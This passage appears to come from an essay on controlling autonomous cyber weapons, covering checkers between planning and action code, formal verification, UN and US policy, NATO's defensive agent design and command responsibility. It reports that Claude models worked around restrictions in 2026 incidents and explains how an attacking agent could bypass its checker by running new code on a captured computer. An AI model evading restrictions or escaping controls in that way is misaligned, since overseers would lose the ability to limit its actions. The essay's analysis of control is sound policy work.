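The makers of Stuxnet and Gauss decided in advance what their programs would do. Neither Fanelli and Conti nor the later survey covers a weapon that makes its own plans. Built-in limits could still work on such a weapon if designers separated its planning software from the code that carries out its actions and placed a checker between them.

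In the ticket shop, the checker might let the agent block no more than 500 visitors at a time and send nothing beyond the shop's own network. A false alarm could still lead the agent to attempt an attack on an innocent company's computer, but the checker would stop it. The most harm the agent could do by blocking visitors would be to turn away 500 customers at a time. The owner would know this without having to predict the agent's plan, and the limit would hold however intelligent the agent was. Tõugu's main conclusion does not account for limits of this kind.

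The checker works only if the agent has no way around it, and Claude models worked around restrictions in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. An attacking agent is especially hard to contain because, once it controls an enemy computer, it may be able to write and run a new program there without the checker. Every restriction also rules out some useful actions, so a commander who is losing has a reason to loosen it.

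### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification could help designers find out whether a checker has gaps. Designers need a specification, such as "no message leaves the shop's network", and a mathematical model of the machine that runs the program. A proof that the program meets the specification covers every case the model allows, and a computer can check each step.

Tõugu called verifying the safety of intelligent cyber weapons "practically impossible" but offered no proof. His closest thing to an argument is the remark that nobody can practically verify what a team of agents will do in all situations. That seems plausible given how many joint states a team can have. Twenty agents with ten possible states each have 10²⁰ joint states. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years, and adding one more agent would make the job ten times longer.

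These numbers rule out checking every state, but a proof does not require that. If designers prove that one agent's code can never send a message outside the network, whatever messages it receives, and all 20 agents run the same code, then no combination of their states will let a message out. An older theoretical result does not rule out such a proof either. Fred Cohen proved that no single algorithm can reliably detect all computer viruses, as Raymond and colleagues recount. His result applies to methods that must work on every program, whereas a weapon's designers need a proof for only one program, which they can write with verification in mind.

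Large proofs of this kind became much more practical in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) states that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for faults in software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

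EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. Just nine bytes can take 2⁷² different values, about 4.7 × 10²¹, which is more than the number of joint states Tõugu's 20 agents would have in the example above. A huge number of cases therefore does not by itself make verification impossible.

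The proofs assume a model of a Linux system on RISC-V, a type of processor. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof that covers the whole run of an x86 program under Linux. Because the proof applies to the machine code, it does not depend on the compiler being correct. This would matter for a weapon, since its makers release the machine code and not the source.

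The 2026 proofs concern crashes and memory errors, which designers can define precisely in terms of the program and the machine. Proving that an agent will respect its commander's intent is a different task, because a rule such as "Do not harm a hospital" would need formal definitions of harm and of a hospital, and a model of the enemy's network. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one way to show that limits on an AI system's autonomy hold, but states that the quality of this evidence depends on how well the verified model matches the real system.

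Stuxnet's makers could in principle have proved that its sabotage code never runs unless the program has detected 33 frequency converters and the required operating pattern. But no proof about the code could have shown that only the intended plant fits that description. They had to rely on intelligence for that, and it could have been wrong.

Today's AI agents add a further difficulty because their plans come from neural networks with enormous numbers of learned values. A designer might prove that the software running such a network never crashes, but that would give no assurance that the network will produce a plan its commander would accept.

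Tõugu's "practically impossible" was therefore too broad. By 2026, designers could prove some important safety properties of software at a scale that had once been impractical. An AI model wrote the proofs, so more intelligent software had made other software easier to control. Tõugu's claim remains sound for the wider kind of safety that a commander cares about, because the specification would have to describe human intentions and an unfamiliar environment.

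### Demanding a guarantee without verification

Tõugu writes in his abstract that designers must "guarantee the appropriate control over these weapons under any circumstances". In the conclusion he says only that they must be "very cautious about guaranteeing" this control, and adds that it will be impossible to verify that agents behave correctly, even with strict constraints.

If a guarantee requires proof, nobody can meet Tõugu's demand for one, and he should have concluded that armies must not deploy intelligent cyber weapons at all, but he did not. His demand is consistent with his doubts about verification if careful testing is enough, but testing falls far short of guaranteeing control "under any circumstances."

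The two positions are easier to reconcile if the guarantee covers only the commander's power to limit and stop an agent, not the quality of its plans. A designer could then try to prove that some of Tõugu's own remedies work, for example that an agent accepts only signed orders and halts 30 minutes after the last one, as long as its clock works and it cannot alter or copy itself. Such a proof would not cover what the agent does during those 30 minutes, and an enemy could still shut the agent down by jamming the link that carries its orders.

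## Where the paper stands in the debate on autonomous weapons

Most of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns machines that find and attack physical targets, such as drones that select and strike vehicles. According to Haataja's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (2024), human rights organisations wanted such lethal weapons banned before anyone built them, arguing that machines lack the judgement that the laws of war require. Tõugu instead asked whether users could control software weapons, and said little about law or killing.

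### Rules that leave software out

The United States adopted its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, five months after Tõugu's talk. The Department of Defense reissued it in January 2023. The 2023 version covers lethal and non-lethal force, as well as "non-kinetic" force, which acts without physical impact. But it does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

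The 2012 version had a similar exclusion. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Vignard reports that people familiar with the directive called the exclusion pragmatic, because the special problems of cyber operations would have delayed a policy that the Pentagon urgently needed for robots. The exclusion therefore doesn't mean that officials thought autonomous software was safe or easy to control. The terms remain in dispute even for physical weapons. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

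The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons have taken place since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A draft from the expert group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can meet this description even if a person set the target's parameters, and even if it only damages objects.

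Read literally, the draft could cover Stuxnet, which found its target and sabotaged it without an operator. That depends on whether a program alone counts as a "weapon", and the draft never mentions software-only weapons. Its safeguards include limits on "geographical scope" and a "defined perimeter", which suggests that the drafters had physical machines in mind. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UNIDIR's field manual for the talks has scenarios for air, land and sea. In 2016, the convention's members asked for more study of the risks that cyber operations pose to autonomous weapons. Tõugu used the drone lost over Iran to illustrate this danger, in which an enemy attacks the links that control a machine, but it is different from the danger of software that makes its own plans.

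The talks have not produced binding rules for physical weapons either. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed that a conference in Geneva in November 2026 should launch negotiations. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a stronger text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that at about two in the morning the text still mentioned negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to the mention of negotiating and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both had been removed by half past three. Løvold writes for a publication of Lex International, an advocacy group that criticised the result,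 but ABC News reported the same outcome.

A separate series of UN meetings deals with states' behaviour in cyberspace. Governments there agreed in 2013, 2015 and 2021 that international law applies to cyber operations, but Haataja finds that they largely ignored autonomy. Vignard noted in 2017 that different diplomats attend the two series and that the cyber experts had not discussed human control of weapons. Neither series has taken up Tõugu's subject, the control of autonomous software weapons, though it belongs to both.

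### Defence at machine speed

Engineers who want autonomous software for defence argue from the speed of attacks, as Tõugu did in 2011. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines had to find and repair flaws in their own software while looking for weaknesses in their opponents'. The agency wanted this done in seconds rather than the months people usually took. Australia's defence scientists similarly hope AI will provide defensive measures "at machine speed and scale".

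A NATO research group, IST-152, proposed a design for such a defender, which Alexander Kott and colleagues published in 2019 as the *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture*. The agent would run on a military computer that enemy malware had entered, for example aboard an unmanned vehicle. It would observe the computer and assess its state, plan a response, carry it out, cooperate with other agents and learn from the results. This design resembles Tõugu's description of an agent with beliefs, goals and plans.

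Kott's group wanted a human controller to be able to observe, direct and change what the agent did. They accepted that this would often be impossible, because the enemy may jam communications and an agent that transmits may give away its position. The agent would therefore have to do most of its work alone, including destructive actions such as deleting infected files. Rules of engagement would govern those actions, and the agent could take them only on the computer it was running on.

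The group acknowledged that the agent might break the computer it was defending or delete important data, and thought commanders should weigh that risk against the harm the enemy would do if the agent did not act. The project continued as research after the group's report, and in 2023 Kott edited a book-length guide to agents of this type.

Tõugu asked designers to guarantee control under any circumstances, but Kott's group treated loss of control in the NATO design as one risk among several. Their standard is more useful for a vehicle under attack and out of contact, because doing nothing can be disastrous too. But it works only because the agent's destructive powers are limited to its own machine. If the agent could also strike at the attacker's computers, the risk would extend to people who had never accepted it.

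### Commanders under existing law

The year after Tõugu's talk, the Tallinn conference was about automation, and lawyers took part alongside engineers. Alessandro Guarino wrote on autonomous agents in cyber offence, and Jody Prescott on what autonomous decision-making means for a responsible cyber commander. William Boothby considered autonomous attack together with cyber deception. The two are connected because an attacker must check that a target is military, and an enemy can make software fail that check by disguising its systems.

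Criminal law has difficulty holding commanders responsible for what such software does. A commander who uses a weapon intending to kill civilians, or knowing that it will, is guilty of a war crime. But a weapon might enter an unfamiliar network, pick its own targets and disable a hospital. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue that the commander in such a case neither intended the crime nor knew that it would happen. Recklessness is not enough for a conviction at the International Criminal Court, so prosecutors might have no one to charge.

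Buchan and Tsagourias propose to fill this gap with command responsibility, the rule that makes commanders criminally liable if they fail to prevent or repress their subordinates' crimes. It has three main elements:

- a relationship between a superior and a subordinate
- a crime that the subordinate has committed or is about to commit
- a commander who knew of it or should have known

Courts developed the rule for soldiers, but Buchan and Tsagourias say that it can fit software because being a subordinate depends on having a place in an organised system of command and control. Like autonomous software, soldiers make independent decisions, but they remain subordinates because the system limits those decisions. A commander directs soldiers through personal and institutional authority and software through technical means, but can plan, supervise and correct in both cases.

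Buchan and Tsagourias extend command and control from people to programs, as Tõugu wanted, and add criminal liability for commanders. The analogy between people and programs holds as long as the commander can really supervise and correct the weapon. If Tõugu's main conclusion is right, and control weakens as software becomes more intelligent, then the analogy fits the most autonomous weapons worst, and those are the weapons for which Buchan and Tsagourias need it. They describe their own example, Stuxnet, as highly autonomous and point out that it could not communicate with its operators once inside the Iranian plant. No one could have corrected it there, so any failure by its commanders must have come earlier, in how they designed, tested or launched it.

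They partly allow for this by distinguishing the general system, which includes training and procedures, from control in a particular case. A court could fault a commander for launching a weapon without adequate testing or a way to stop it, which seems the most promising use of the rule. The second element is harder to satisfy, because a program has no criminal intent and a prosecutor would need to explain in what sense it committed a crime.

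Haataja avoids this problem by treating autonomous software as a tool with no legal status of its own. He is concerned with states' obligations to one another, so he judges an operation mainly by its effects in another country. In his view, autonomy is "a form of control as opposed to an absence of control", which people exercise in advance by choosing the goal and writing the software. The core legal questions are therefore the same as for any cyber operation, but autonomy complicates them and makes violations more likely, especially when AI produces effects that nobody intended.

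Haataja thinks that states launching attacks generally know the expected effects beforehand and can design the software to stay within the law. That fits Stuxnet's sabotage better than it fits an agent that makes its own plan on an unfamiliar network. He considers automatic "hack-backs", in which a defensive system retaliates against a computer in another country, much less straightforward, because the software would have to make legal and factual judgements that are difficult even for people.

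Suppose that a hack-back is lawful only if the system gets four things right: that an attack is under way, which computer it comes from, who is responsible, and what striking back will damage. If each judgement is correct 95 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are correct is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

Nearly one strike in five would be based on a mistake. In practice, errors would not be independent, and an attacker could cause them deliberately by working through a hijacked computer in a neutral country.

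### The call for new limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doubts that existing law is enough. In an appeal to governments, it called for immediate negotiations on a legally binding instrument for autonomous weapons, with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the week of the Geneva conference, the ICRC urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

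"Meaningful human control" has been a major topic at the UN talks for about a decade. It requires more than a person pressing a button, but governments disagree about how much more. The US Department of Defense asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which lets the Department decide what is appropriate. The expert group's draft asks for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The ICRC (2026) argues in a working paper for the group that human control is meaningful only if a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets in a way that is "adequately predictable and reliable".

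Three days after the Geneva conference ended, the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, addressed the UN Security Council. The title of her statement, that no weapon, technology or method of war should put hostilities beyond human control, is broad enough to include software (ICRC, 2026). Tõugu could have endorsed that sentence, but he did not ask for a treaty and left it to designers to ensure control.

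Vignard gives a reason to include software in any new rules. Her UNIDIR paper lists "unintended interactions and emergent behaviours" among the ways autonomous weapons and cyber operations may affect each other. An autonomous drone depends on code, and another country's autonomous code may attack it. Rules that covered only the drone would not address interactions between the two. Tõugu's unwanted coalitions are a special case in which the agents cooperate, but agents that merely react to one another could do as much harm.

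The safeguards in the expert group's December 2025 draft are close to Tõugu's. The group adopted a weaker final report in September 2026, but the draft still shows what limits on physical weapons would mean for software.

| Safeguard in the draft | Tõugu's nearest proposal | Problem for software |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements | Known platforms and strict constraints | A program can check a clock or a counter, but a network has no clear boundary |
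| Stop the system from significantly changing its mission without a person | None, though his scenario of 2045 shows the danger | Designers must decide when a new plan amounts to a new mission |
| Allow timely deactivation, or build in self-destruction | Backdoors, forced destruction and self-destruction after silence | The link may fail, and copies may survive |
| Test in realistic simulations | Careful testing of situation awareness | Attackers may not know the network they will enter |

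Tõugu most needed the ban on weapons changing their own missions, because it would have ruled out the goal-setting agents in his 2045 scenario.

### Where the disagreements lie

Much of the debate is about what a commander must be able to foresee. Under British military doctrine, which Buchan and Tsagourias quote, an autonomous aircraft's overall activity is expected to be predictable even if its individual actions are not. The UN draft likewise calls for commanders to anticipate a weapon's effects and does not mention its individual actions. Tõugu's evidence is mostly about individual actions, which could be unpredictable without violating either standard. He also makes the stronger claim that teams of agents may produce overall results that no one expected. If he is right, such teams would fail both standards.

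Tõugu gives less weight than one might expect to whether a person can step in before the damage is done. Vignard observes that some automatic responses to network attacks are already too fast for people to watch or control in real time. Tõugu relied on emergency stops and self-destruction rather than human approval of each action. The UN draft also accepts these two measures, and both allow some harm before they take effect. People who think meaningful human control requires a decision about each attack would reject this approach, and their rule would also exclude most of what makes autonomous cyber defence useful.

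Another question is whether defenders deserve looser rules. A firewall blocks traffic without human approval, and Haataja finds nothing in international law against that. But "defensive" can also describe software that strikes back. Edward Snowden, the former intelligence contractor, alleged that a US programme called MonsterMind might be able to do this automatically against the source of an attack, and he warned that a mistake could start a war. Tõugu counted software that acts against attackers as a cyber weapon, whatever its owner's motive. In his scenario, it is the defenders' agents whose developers give them too much freedom.

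Haataja's distinction between effects at home and effects abroad is a better basis for rules than the one between defence and attack. Rules based on it would let the NATO group's agent delete files on its own vehicle, and would place the strictest limits on automatic retaliation. An agent operating at home can still do serious damage, such as by disconnecting a hospital it was meant to protect, but the state that deployed it has the authority to stop it and to answer for the harm.
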